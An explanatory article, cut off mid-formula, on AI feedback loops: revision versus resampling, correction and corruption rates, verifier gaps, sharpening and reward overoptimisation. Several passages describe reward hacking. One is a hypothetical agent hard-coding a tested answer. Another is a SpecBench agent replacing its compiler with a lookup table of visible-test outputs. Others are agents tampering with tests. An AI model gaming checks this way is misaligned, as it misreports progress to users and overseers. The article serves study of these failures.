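# Feedback loops in which AI systems use evaluation signals to revise their work and to learn

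## What an evaluation feedback loop consists of

An evaluation feedback loop is a procedure in which an AI system produces an answer, something assesses that answer, and the assessment changes what the system does next. The next step may be another attempt at the same task, or a different way of handling tasks that come later. Such loops are much older than chatbots. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards, has always worked this way, usually with a number as the feedback and a training algorithm to act on it. Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, added a cheaper route: they can read a sentence about what went wrong and act on it in the same conversation, with no retraining. Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Seq@K*, a study of how well models use feedback, call this cycle of proposal, feedback and revision the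 dominant pattern in the use of AI agents today. (An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code interpreter.)

The practical question is when such a loop makes the work better, and when it only makes the assessment more favourable.

### The parts, in one example

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to write a function that returns the median of a list of numbers. The median is the middle value of the sorted list, or the average of the two middle values if the list has an even length. The programmer supplies three unit tests, small programs that run the function on a known input and compare its output with the correct answer. The function should return 5 for [5], 2 for [3, 1, 2], and 2.5 for [4, 1, 3, 2].

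In the first round the agent writes code that sorts the list, halves its length, rounds down, and returns the element at that position, counting from zero. The first two tests pass. The third fails because the function returns 3 when the sorted list is 1, 2, 3, 4. The test program prints the failing input, the expected value (2.5) and the returned value (3). The control code adds this message and the failed function to the conversation and calls the model again. In the second round the agent adds a branch for lists of even length, which averages the two middle elements. All three tests pass and the loop ends.

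Here the model is the generator, the test suite is the evaluator, and the printed message is the feedback. An update rule determines what the feedback changes, which in this example is only the text of the conversation. A stopping rule ends the loop when every test passes or after a fixed number of attempts. In most systems, the update and stopping rules are part of the model's harness, the prompts, tools, memory and control code around it.

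Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, write the update rule in a general form:

Π′ = f(Π, τ, r)

Π is the current system, meaning the model together with its prompt, memory, tools and control flow. τ is the record of what the system did on the task, r is the feedback, and f turns these into a new system, Π′. The notation is useful mainly because it does not specify which part of Π changes. Gao and colleagues use "self-evolving" only for systems where the change persists, which would exclude the median example.

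The stopping rule deserves more attention than it usually gets. A loop that uses unit tests can stop when the tests pass, but an AI evaluator asked for criticism can nearly always find some. Anthropic's *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* (2026), a guide from the company that makes Claude, warns of loops in which the evaluator keeps raising minor issues and the generator keeps making small changes long after quality has levelled off. It advises setting a quality threshold and a maximum number of rounds before starting. Stopping also protects right answers. Any revision has a correction rate, the share of wrong answers it makes right, and a corruption rate, the share of right answers it makes wrong. If the loop stops as soon as the evaluator accepts an answer, a right answer is at risk only when the evaluator wrongly rejects it.

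### Evaluators and what they send back

These loops use three kinds of evaluator: deterministic checks, judge models and people. A deterministic check is a mechanical test with a fixed rule, and a judge model is a language model instructed to score or criticise an answer.

| Evaluator | Cost | Coverage | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic check (unit test, proof checker, word count) | Lowest; runs in bulk and repeats exactly | Only what someone wrote a rule for | Fails a valid answer in an unexpected form; passes a wrong answer that no rule touches |
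| Judge model | A model call for every verdict | Wide, including style and completeness | Varies between runs; favours long answers or answers in a certain position |
| Person | Highest, and slow | Widest, including wishes nobody wrote down | Reviewers disagree, have biases, and see only a small sample |

In the median example, a judge model might detect that the function crashes on an empty list, a case that none of the three tests covers. Only the programmer could add that the data contain blanks and that the function should skip them.

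Deterministic checks are wrong more often than their reputation suggests. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a flaw in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. A task can require a script without specifying where to save it, while the tests check only one location, so correct work can fail. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026), which builds Alibaba's Qwen models, found test suites that hard-coded typos as the expected output. The team rates evaluators on how well they scale, how much of the user's intent they capture, and how reliable they remain when a generator optimises against them. It concludes that tests capture only a small part of the intent, judge models become unreliable under optimisation, and expert review cannot scale. This is a fair rule of thumb, but the paper is generous in calling unit tests "relatively robust", since it also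 describes agents that looked up published fixes or tampered with the tests.

Researchers have also documented the errors that judge models make. In *A Survey on the Feedback Mechanism of LLM-based AI Agents*, Liu, Bai and colleagues report that these models favour answers in certain positions, favour wordy answers, and are weak at grading mathematics.

An evaluator's feedback takes one of three forms: a pass or fail, a number ("two of three tests passed"), or a written critique. A number lets a program rank several candidates and keep the best, but it gives the generator little idea of what to change. A critique can identify what to change if it contains an outside signal, which is information the generator did not supply itself.

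Yen and colleagues tested how the content of feedback affects later attempts. They gave five models 30 tasks each from a benchmark that grades answers against a rubric, a list of requirements, and measured the share of initially failed requirements that the best later attempt met. That share was 36.5% for fresh attempts with no feedback, 34.4% when the model was told only that it had failed, and 36.8% when it received a critique from a model that had not seen the rubric. Critiques gave a measurable benefit only when the critic had the rubric, which raised the share to 73.8%.

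A pass-or-fail verdict is also an outside signal, and although it carries little information, it helps some models a lot. On two coding benchmarks, it raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate by 17 to 26 percentage points compared with fresh attempts, apparently because the model could work out for itself why the code had failed. For two other models, the verdict changed the success rate by at most 3.3 points.

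### Within a task and across tasks

The median loop is a within-task loop, meaning that it uses evaluation to revise the current answer. The agent doesn't retain the lesson about even-length lists after the conversation ends, so it may make the same mistake if asked next week for a function that computes quartiles. An across-task loop uses evaluation to change how the system does later tasks. Self-Refine, a method in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answer, is a within-task loop. Reflexion, which stores written reflections on failed attempts, is a borderline case, and Liu and colleagues list it under both.

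*FilingLoop* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) runs both kinds of loop in one system but keeps them separate. Its agents work on 380 tasks reconstructed from correspondence between companies and the US Securities and Exchange Commission. One agent looks for gaps in a company's filing and another revises the filing in response, and they can repeat this within a case. The system turns the results for each requirement into written guidance for later cases only after a separate grader has locked the scores. The model's weights, the numbers that training sets, never change. Compared with a control version that does the same revising but carries nothing forward, the guidance raised the share of fulfilled requirements from 24.28% to 27.96%, at 5.8% higher cost. The gain is modest, and it rests on one grading model that nobody checked against human graders. But only the first run at each task counts,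 so the gain cannot come from retrying a task after its feedback is out.

There are four places to keep a lesson:

- The conversation. This is where the test message went in the median example, and it lasts as long as the task.
- A memory file, which the agent reads at the start of later tasks. It might hold a line such as "check lists of even length".
- The prompt or the harness. A developer, or another agent, could add a step that makes every run try edge cases before submitting code.
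- The weights. Further training can build the habit into the model itself.

Chase (2026), in *Continual learning for AI agents*, makes a similar division and points out that a memory file often belongs to one user or team, while developers mostly change the harness and the weights for an agent as a whole. Training the weights on new material can also degrade what the model could do before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting that changes to memory or the harness largely avoid.

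### Revising, resampling and picking the best

When the first version of the median function fails, the harness can use more computation in several ways. It can have the model revise the code. It can instead discard the code and ask the model the original question again, which is called resampling and produces a new, independent answer. Or it can draw several answers at once and use some method to pick the best.

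Revision should be compared with resampling that uses the same amount of compute. Resampling means generating several answers separately and using tests to select one. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* = 0.5 and five attempts, that is about 97%. A revision loop that raises the success rate from 50% to 90% in five rounds therefore does worse than generating five answers and selecting one with the tests.

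*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) compares revision with blind retries, in which the model starts afresh without seeing its failed program or the test output. A coding model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 56.6% of a set of short Python tasks at the first attempt. With up to eight rounds of revision, in which it saw both, it reached 68.8%, an apparent gain of 12.2 points. With up to eight blind retries, it reached 74.9%. The cause seems to be that models anchor on their earlier attempt. Across three model sizes, models that saw their failed program wrote a nearly identical one in 33–68% of retries, compared with 2–14% when they started afresh.

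These were small models, and the two methods were statistically tied at 7 billion parameters. Resampling is not generally better than revising. In *CUDABeaver* (2026), a benchmark of debugging code for graphics processors, four of seven models did better by revising within a budget of five calls, two did better by resampling, and one showed no real difference.

Picking the best of several answers adds another point of failure, because the selection can go wrong. Unit tests can select the answer, or the harness can keep the most common one if answers are short enough to match. Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, drew eight answers to each of a set of mathematics problems and compared this kind of vote with asking the same model to choose. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the vote scored 8.0 points higher on one benchmark and 11.3 points higher on the other. For a 7-billion-parameter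 model, it scored only 2.0 and 1.3 points higher, differences too small to distinguish from chance. Both methods used the same eight answers, so the model's lower scores when choosing came from the selection alone.

### Score and goal

The score is what the evaluator measures, and the goal is what people want from the work. In the median example, the score is the number of tests passed out of three, and the goal is a function that returns the median of any list. In the run described above, the function got closer to the goal as its score rose.

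Suppose instead that in the second round the agent reads that [4, 1, 3, 2] should have given 2.5, and adds one line to its code that returns 2.5 for that exact list. The score rises from two to three, as before, and the stopping rule ends the loop, but the function still returns 20 for the list [10, 20], whose median is 15. This is reward hacking, which means raising the score by means that do not serve the goal. Nothing inside the loop can detect it, but a held-out test, one not used in the loop, can detect it if it checks a list such as [10, 20].

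An agent can also fail a held-out test without cheating. Suppose the agent had subtracted 0.5 from the upper middle value in every list of even length. That rule also passes all three tests, since 3 minus 0.5 is 2.5, and it is correct whenever the two middle values are consecutive whole numbers. For [10, 20], it gives 19.5 instead of 15. The rule generalises badly, but it doesn't copy any answers. *Countdown-Code* (2026), a study of how reward hacking arises in training, makes the same distinction. It counts a solution as hacking if it copies values from the visible tests or returns hard-coded results designed to pass them.

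Special-casing also happens when agents build whole programs. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build programs against visible tests, then ran held-out tests that combined the same features. One agent, asked to write a compiler for the C programming language, ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line lookup table. Its program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

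Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search procedure kept whichever candidate scored highest on the visible tests, so it kept the table. Zhao and colleagues found that such deliberate exploits were rare. Far more often, features worked individually but failed when combined.

### Three kinds of evidence

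Theory can show under what conditions a loop must improve or must drift, but its conclusions hold only as far as its assumptions do. For example, the formula for repeated attempts assumes that attempts are independent and that the evaluator never errs. But if the model has misread the task, all five attempts may fail together.

Controlled experiments have two recurring faults. The first is that the correct answer leaks into the loop. Mirzaei cites an earlier finding by Huang and colleagues that reported gains from self-correction often came from using the correct answer to decide when to stop, so answers that were already right were never revised and made worse. Test output can also leak the answer, as when the message "expected 2.5" supplied the value used in the special-casing line. The second fault is that the methods being compared use different numbers of model calls. Three rounds of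 Self-Refine take seven calls, but many studies have compared such methods with a single call.

Reports from deployed systems cover real tasks and real users but rarely include a control. Chase, whose company LangChain sells tools for recording what agents do, says that changes based on such records improved the company's own agent on Terminal-Bench, but gives no figures for an unchanged version run alongside it. When a team changes the model, the prompts and the tests within a few weeks, it can't tell from better results alone which change caused them.

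## Theory of what a loop can gain

A round of revision adds the wrong answers it fixes and subtracts the right answers it breaks. Suppose a model gets a share *p* of a set of questions right, and revision has a correction rate *c* and a corruption rate γ. Since wrong answers make up 1 − *p* of the set and right answers make up *p*:

change in accuracy = (1 − p)c − pγ

This is bookkeeping. It holds exactly for any set of answers, provided the same rule grades them before and after revision. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, derives it and notes that Liu and Meng found it independently in the same year. Revision raises accuracy when the first term is larger than the second, which gives the break-even condition:

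c > γ × p/(1 − p)

The multiplier p/(1 − p) is the number of right answers for every wrong one, which is 3 at 75% accuracy and 19 at 95%. A model that is right 95% of the time therefore gains from revision only if it corrects its wrong answers at more than 19 times the rate at which it corrupts its right ones. Since the correction rate *c* cannot exceed 1, revision lowers this model's accuracy whenever the corruption rate is above 1/19, or about 5.3%. The same revision prompt, with the same two rates, can raise accuracy on hard questions and lower it on easy ones.

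In one of Reitich's experiments, the open model Llama 3.2 solved 500 arithmetic problems, then solved them again after reading worked solutions from another open model, Mistral. It fixed 32 of its 81 wrong answers and broke 114 of its 419 right ones, so its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. Its accuracy would have fallen even if it had fixed all 81. When Mistral read Llama's solutions instead, it fixed 263 answers and broke 10, and its accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%.

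Accuracy before and after a revision is not enough to determine the two rates. Reitich reworks a 2024 result from Jie Huang's group, in which GPT-4 got 191 of 200 school mathematics problems right and only 183 after reviewing its answers. It started with nine wrong answers, so it may have fixed none and broken eight, or fixed all nine and broken seventeen. When GPT-4 revised only the answers that were wrong according to the answer key, its score rose to 195, so it must have fixed four.

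The identity also gives fixes and breaks equal weight, which users may not. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) gives each broken answer a weight λ relative to a fixed one. The break-even condition becomes c > λγp/(1 − p), before counting the cost of the extra model call. If breaking an answer matters twice as much as fixing one, c must be more than 38 times γ at 95% accuracy.

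### Many rounds

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, extend the calculation to repeated revision by assuming that *c* and γ stay the same in every round. After one more round, the right answers are those that stayed right plus those that revision fixed:

new p = (1 − γ)p + c(1 − p)

Accuracy stops changing when fixes and breaks cancel out. Writing U for that accuracy, (1 − U)c = Uγ, so U = c/(c + γ). Subtracting U from both sides of the formula for the new *p* shows that each round multiplies the distance to U by the same factor, α = 1 − γ − c. It follows that:

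accuracy after t rounds = U − α^t(U − p)

With a correction rate of 25% and a corruption rate of 5%, U is 0.25/0.30, or 83.3%, and α is 0.7, so each round closes 30% of the remaining distance to the limit. The last row of the table uses the same correction rate with no corruption.

| Start and rates | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 5 | Round 10 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, c = 0.25, γ = 0.05 | 67.0% | 71.9% | 75.3% | 79.4% | 82.7% | 83.3% |
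| 90%, c = 0.25, γ = 0.05 | 88.0% | 86.6% | 85.6% | 84.5% | 83.5% | 83.3% |
| 60%, c = 0.25, γ = 0 | 70.0% | 77.5% | 83.1% | 90.5% | 97.7% | 100% |

The limit does not depend on the starting accuracy. It is also the accuracy that a single round of revision leaves unchanged, so revision helps a model that starts below it and harms one that starts above it.

A perfect check sets γ to zero, because the loop stops as soon as an answer is right. The formula then becomes 1 − (1 − c)^t(1 − p), which tends to 100% as *t* grows for any correction rate above zero, because the loop keeps revising every wrong answer. Resampling with the same check gives the same formula, with the success rate of a fresh attempt in place of *c*. Revising therefore beats resampling only if the model fixes a failed answer more often than a fresh attempt at the same question would succeed.

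Yang and colleagues tested the formula with eight models and eight datasets, though not in every combination. They estimated the two rates from a single round, used them to predict accuracy in later rounds, and compared the predictions with results from five rounds of asking each model the same question again. The predicted and measured curves lie close together in their plots. When they set the starting accuracy of Llama3-8B to values from 0% to 100%, accuracy always converged to the same level. On school mathematics, the prompt "Are you sure?" made the same model abandon right answers. This moved the limit below the starting accuracy, and accuracy declined as the formula predicts.

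In a separate test, *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* (2025) simulated ten turns of repeated questioning with fixed transition probabilities. Simulated accuracy at the tenth turn was off by 0.38% for GPT-4.1-nano and 3.76% for Gemini 1.5 Flash. These are good fits, but both tests used small or old models. Yang and colleagues also showed the model only its latest answer in each round, which makes constant rates more likely than in an agent that keeps the whole conversation.

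They write that their theory "almost announces the death of intrinsic self-correction", meaning revision without outside feedback. This is an overstatement, because a limit of 83% is a useful gain for a model that starts at 60%, and a better prompt or further training can raise the limit. *Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning* (2025), which describes repeated revision with the same two-state model, proposes training models directly for a higher correction rate and a lower corruption rate. It also points out that accuracy approaches its limit exponentially even when a model rarely fixes anything. This can still be slow. With a correction rate of 2% and a corruption rate of 1%, the limit is 67%, but it takes 23 rounds to close half the gap between the starting accuracy and the limit. *MarkovScale* (2026) uses the two-state model to derive conditions under which further rounds help.

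### When the rates are not constant

The identity for one round needs no assumptions about the model, but the formula for many rounds assumes that the rates stay constant. They change from round to round whenever some questions are easier to fix than others. Suppose 40 of 100 answers are wrong, and each round of revision has a 50% chance of fixing each of 20 wrong answers and no chance of fixing the other 20. The first round fixes 10 of the 40 on average, a correction rate of 25%. Only 10 of the remaining 30 are fixable, so the second round fixes 5, a rate of 17%. With a perfect check, accuracy rises from 60% to 70% to 75% and levels off at 80%, while the formula predicts 100%.

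Something like this seems to happen in practice. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), a DeepSeek model corrected 20% of its errors in the first round and gained little afterwards. If it had kept correcting 20% of its remaining errors each round, with no relapses, it would have corrected 49% by the third round. GPT-3.5 had corrected 68% by that point, and a Claude model 61%. The paper attributes the difference to stronger models making fewer but deeper errors. Calculation slips, which a second look can catch, made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors but only 22% of DeepSeek's. The idea is plausible, but three models are too few to establish it.

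The rates also vary with the kind of task. Reitich measured them on arithmetic problems of five levels of complexity and used them to predict accuracy on new problems. When the new set had the same mix of levels, the average error was 0.8 percentage points. When it contained only one level, the error rose to 7.1 points, and measuring separate rates for each level roughly halved that error. Predictions across two different, successive revision steps had the same weakness. For pairs of linear equations, predictions of final accuracy were off by 12 points when the rates were pooled over all tasks and by 1.7 points when they were measured on such equations alone.

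Changing what the model reads can affect its rates as much as changing the task. Reitich had Llama 3.2 revise 357 Python programs that already passed their tests, and it broke 28 of them. When the prompt also included material written by Mistral, Llama broke 100. A pair of rates therefore describes one model with one prompt, one kind of task and one set of inputs, and a developer who changes any of these has to measure the rates again.

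### The generation-verification gap

The two rates do not explain why a model's second answer should be better than its first. One possible reason is that judging an answer is often easier than producing it. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure this advantage as the generation-verification gap:

gap(f, g) = J(f filtered by g) − J(f)

Here f is the generator, g is the evaluator, and J is the average quality of the answers. The gap is the average quality of the answers that g accepts minus the average quality of all the answers. When the same model is both generator and evaluator, the gap measures how much it could gain by checking its own work.

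Suppose a model answers one question 100 times and gets it right 60 times. It then checks every answer and accepts 90% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones, which leaves 54 right answers and 16 wrong ones. The share of right answers rises from 60% to 77%, so the gap is 17 points. Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which divides the gap by the room for improvement. Here it is 17 out of 40 points, or 43%.

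The gap connects directly to the correction and corruption rates. Suppose the loop draws one fresh answer whenever the check rejects the first. If *a* is the share of right answers that the check accepts and *b* the share of wrong ones, the correction rate is (1 − b)p and the corruption rate is (1 − a)(1 − p). Putting these into the identity gives:

change in accuracy = p(1 − p)(a − b)

In the example the gain is 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 12 points. The loop gains only if the check accepts right answers more often than wrong ones, so being equally strict with both does not help. The gain also approaches zero as *p* approaches 0, because nearly all fresh draws are wrong, or 1, because there is little left to fix. If the loop keeps drawing until the check accepts an answer, and the check always gives the same answer the same verdict, accuracy ends at 77%, the accuracy of the filtered set. More rounds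 cannot raise it, because the loop never replaces a wrong answer that the check has accepted.

Song and colleagues had models from several families answer each question 128 times and check their own answers. On mathematics, the gap was zero or negative for the smallest models with nearly all checking methods, even though these models solved some of the problems. With some methods, such as asking for a reasoned score, the relative gap grew steadily with the computation used to train the model.

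They then turned the filter into a training loop. A model answered school mathematics problems, discarded the answers it judged wrong, trained on the rest and started again. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar speed for models from 7 billion to 72 billion parameters. Single answers became more accurate, but the chance that at least one of many answers was right fell. Song and colleagues suspect that the models failed to recognise rare right answers, and that training then made those answers less likely. Part of the early gain in the two smaller models came from learning to put the answer in the format the benchmark required, not from better reasoning.

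A related theory leads to the same pattern. *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025) treats the gap between how well a model checks answers and how well it solves problems as a store of energy that training uses up. It predicts that performance approaches a limit exponentially, and its experiments confirm this. It also predicts that a limited amount of outside data may raise the limit by making the model better at checking.

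On some tasks there is hardly any gap. Song and colleagues tested Qwen-2 models on trivia questions. The largest got 41% right, yet the gap was below one point at every size, presumably because a model that doesn't know a fact cannot check it either. Checking a completed Sudoku grid is far easier than filling one in, but on small puzzles only the largest models had a clear gap, and for smaller models it was about zero. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 solved 9% of the puzzles, and filtering added 17 points. A task that is easy to check in principle may therefore still be too hard for a particular model to check.

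Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) found in *The Future of Facts* that the result for trivia does not always hold. They trained open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease, and tested them during training. The models learned to confirm a fact before they could produce it, but this gap usually closed with more training. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed a similar pattern for real facts from 2002 to 2024. They did best on share prices, which many texts report, followed by basketball scores and then lottery numbers.

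The two findings are compatible because they concern different kinds of checking. Davidson and colleagues mostly had the model judge whether a given statement was true or false, while Song and colleagues had it filter its own answers. A model may recognise a half-learned fact when someone else states it but never produce it, so the filter has no correct answer to select.

### Sharpening

Filtering many answers for every question takes a lot of compute. Training can teach the model to give the preferred answer at the first attempt. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024; a different group from Jie Huang's) call this sharpening in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*. In the simplest version, the reward for a response is the probability that the model assigns to it. No answer key or person is involved, and training moves probability onto responses that the model could already produce.

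A model may need training to give the response it already finds most likely, because it writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the likeliest first token need not begin the likeliest response. Suppose a model opens with A 60% of the time and then continues in one of three equally likely ways, so each of those responses has a probability of 20%. It opens with B the other 40% of the time and always continues in the same way, so that response has a probability of 40%. The response starting with B is the likeliest, but a model that always picks the likeliest next token starts with A. Finding the likeliest response can take an impractical amount of search, while calculating the probability of a given response is easy, so there is a generation-verification gap within the model's own probabilities.

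Huang and colleagues study a method that draws many responses to each question, keeps the one the model gives the highest probability, and trains the model on those responses. They prove that the method works if the model produces its most likely response often enough for sampling to find it. A response with a probability of one in a thousand takes about a thousand draws to find. They also show that, in the worst case, every method limited to drawing and scoring responses needs more samples as the probability of the most likely response falls. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual responses can do better, but only under extra assumptions about the model.

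In their experiments, choosing the most likely of 50 responses beat drawing just one for every combination of model and task. Training on these chosen responses raised the accuracy of Phi3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, by 19% on competition mathematics and by 2% on school mathematics, relative to picking the most likely token at each step. These figures come from the best point in each training run, so they somewhat overstate the gains.

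This process does not ensure that the most likely response is correct. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), a theoretical study of the same kind of reward, describes the training loop as entirely self-contained, reinforcing whatever the model already rates as plausible. A common form of sharpening raises every response's probability to a power, often 4, and rescales the results to add up to one. If a model gives a right answer 60% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, a power of 4 raises the right answer's probability to 84%. If the percentages are reversed, the right answer's probability falls from 40% to 16%.

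Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, trained models towards this sharpened distribution. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved from 73.1% to 78.4% on competition mathematics and from 35.9% to 41.0% on graduate-level science questions. Phi-3.5-mini gained about five points in mathematics and almost nothing in science. A Qwen model without instruction training ended up giving very short answers, which have an advantage because every extra token lowers the probability of the whole response. Much of the gain in mathematics did not require training. Drawing several answers from the original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and keeping the one with the highest average token probability gave 77.0%.

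Strong sharpening also reduced the variety of answers, as self-training did in Song and colleagues' experiments. But Talwar and colleagues found that milder sharpening, with a power of 1.5, raised the chance that at least one of many attempts would succeed. Some of the resulting correct answers were ones the model had rarely given before.

### The information objection

There is a general argument that none of this should work. The data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, implies that material generated from a model cannot contain more information about the world than the model does. If P is the model, Q is the data it generates and X is what it is trying to learn, then:

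I(Q; X) ≤ I(P; X)

I stands for mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) applies the inequality to self-training. The next model depends only on the current model and the data it generated, so its information about X cannot exceed the current model's.

The theorem is correct, but it ignores limits on computation. The factors of 8,051, which are 83 and 97, contain no information that the number itself does not, yet most people learn something when they see them. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) explains that the standard theory assumes an observer with unlimited computing power, who would see the factors at once. A language model has a limited amount of computation for each token, so drawing many answers and checking them can extract information that a single pass did not. Huang and colleagues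 describe this as access to hidden knowledge, and *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) adopts their view that the gains are computational, not statistical. The theorem's limit still holds, since more computation improves access to information without exceeding what the inputs contain, according to *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026).

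This reply is convincing for tasks where the available material determines the answer, such as Sudoku, mathematical proof, or writing code from a complete specification. It doesn't apply when the material lacks a needed fact, such as the blanks in the programmer's data in the median example or the rubric in Yen and colleagues' experiment.

The inequality does not limit an outside signal, because the signal does not come from the model, but the information it adds can be small. A pass-or-fail verdict carries at most one bit on average, when both outcomes are equally likely, and only about 0.29 bits if the agent's code passes 95% of the time. A message that gives the failing input and the expected output can carry much more.

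## Theory of why a rising score can part from the goal

An outside signal brings in new information, but it also brings in the evaluator's mistakes. For any answer:

score = goal + error

Here "goal" means the answer's true quality, on the same scale as the score. Suppose a judge model scores ten drafts that are all worth exactly 5 points, and each score is off by a random amount between −2 and +2. The highest score will be about 6.6 on average, but the draft that receives it is still worth 5, so the extra 1.6 points come entirely from error.

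When the drafts differ in quality, picking the highest score picks high quality and flattering error together. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (a different group from the Gao, Geng and colleagues of the survey), give the split for quality and error that are independent and follow bell curves:

expected gain in quality = gain in score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

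Suppose an answer's score is its true quality plus random noise, and both have a standard deviation of 1. On average, half of any gain in score is then a real gain in quality. The best-scoring of 100 answers scores about 3.5 points above average but is only 1.8 points better than average. Drawing more answers still helps, since the best-scoring of 10 is only 1.1 points better than average. With noise of this kind, the score overstates the gain, but choosing higher-scoring answers never lowers quality on average.

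### Errors that selection finds

Quality can fall when the errors depend on what the answer is like. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers:

| Answer | How often the model gives it | Quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The score looks sound in ordinary use, because it ranks A above B and the model hardly ever gives C. But C has a superficial feature that the evaluator overrates. Now suppose a loop draws *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-n. The averages work out as follows:

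| Answers drawn | 1 | 4 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.552 | 0.613 | 0.624 | 0.627 | 0.633 | 0.637 |
| Average quality | 0.743 | 0.844 | 0.808 | 0.734 | 0.582 | 0.466 |

The first few draws mostly replace B with A, which is a real improvement. Further draws mostly make C more likely to appear, and the loop picks C whenever it does. By 20 draws the loop does worse than a single answer taken without selection, even though its average score has kept rising.

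*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) gives a worst-case result that also relies on a rare, overrated answer. If the evaluator's typical error is ε, then in some cases best-of-n loses at least an amount proportional to ε√n, up to a cap, so quadrupling the number of draws doubles this minimum loss until it reaches the cap.

Not every flawed score behaves this way. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) points out that an evaluator adding the same constant to every score is wrong about every answer but still ranks them all correctly, so selection does no harm. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves only under stated conditions that improvement is followed by decline. As Wahi notes, its analysis also allows steady improvement, immediate decline, and decline followed by improvement. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026),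 a survey, relies on this analysis when it describes improvement followed by decline as inevitable for a broad class of selection methods, so that claim needs qualifying.

### The ceiling set by an imperfect checker

A pass-or-fail check goes wrong in a simpler way. Suppose a checker passes every right answer and a share *f* of the wrong ones, and the generator is right with probability *p*. With *p* = 0.2 and *f* = 0.05, 1,000 answers include 200 right ones, which all pass, and 800 wrong ones, of which 40 pass. So 200 of the 240 accepted answers are right, or 83%. In general:

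share of accepted answers that are right = p/(p + (1 − p)f)

On a harder question, with *p* = 0.01, the same checker passes 10 right answers and about 50 wrong ones, so the share of passing answers that are right drops to 17%. This share is the accuracy of the filtered set from the previous section, so more tries cannot raise it, although they do make it more likely that some answer passes.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the exact chance of submitting a right answer after N tries:

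success = (a/s)(1 − (1 − s)^N)

Here *a* is the chance that one try is both right and accepted, and *s* is the chance that it is accepted, whether or not it is right. On the harder question, a batch of 100 tries contains at least one right answer 63% of the time, but the loop submits a right answer only 17% of the time.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this ceiling on two sets of short Python tasks. They used each benchmark's original unit tests as the checker and a much larger set of hidden tests to decide which solutions were correct. Even with unlimited tries, several weaker models could not match the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o. The ceiling does not apply to proof checkers, because they never accept an invalid proof and *f* is therefore zero.

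The share *f* depends on the generator as well as the checker. In the same data, Iyengar found that *f* rose with the strength of the model, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. This is consistent with the result for weaker models, because strong models write few wrong programs, even though those few are harder to catch. A model that is right 90% of the time has a ceiling of 97% even if *f* is 31%, while one that is right 10% of the time has a ceiling of 88% with *f* at 1.5%. A developer who changes the model has to measure *f* again, as with the correction and corruption rates.

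Across many tasks, extra tries can do harm, because easy tasks leave the loop early and mostly hard ones remain. Stroebl and colleagues model this with figures for Llama 3.1 8B. It succeeds on 87% of tries at easy tasks, which make up 58% of the total, and on 13% of tries at the hard ones. The checker passes a quarter of its wrong answers. On the first try, 84% of accepted answers are right. By the third try, 97% of the remaining tasks are hard, and only 42% of the answers accepted on that try are right. If an accepted wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the loop should stop after two tries, even if computation is free. In their measurements, when a wrong answer did four times as much harm as a right one did good, the best limit was five tries or fewer for all four models.

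### Overoptimisation curves

Finding where quality peaks requires measuring the goal throughout the optimisation, which is expensive if people do the judging. Gao and colleagues replaced the people with a large reward model, a language model trained on human choices between pairs of answers to give each answer a score. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimised a language model against the smaller reward models and tracked the gold score.

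They measured the amount of optimisation by KL divergence, which expresses how far a model's distribution of answers has moved from where it started:

KL = sum over all answers of new probability × log(new probability/old probability)

If a model used to give two answers equally often and now gives them 90% and 10% of the time, the divergence is 0.9 × log 1.8 + 0.1 × log 0.2, or 0.37 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). For best-of-n there is a formula:

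KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

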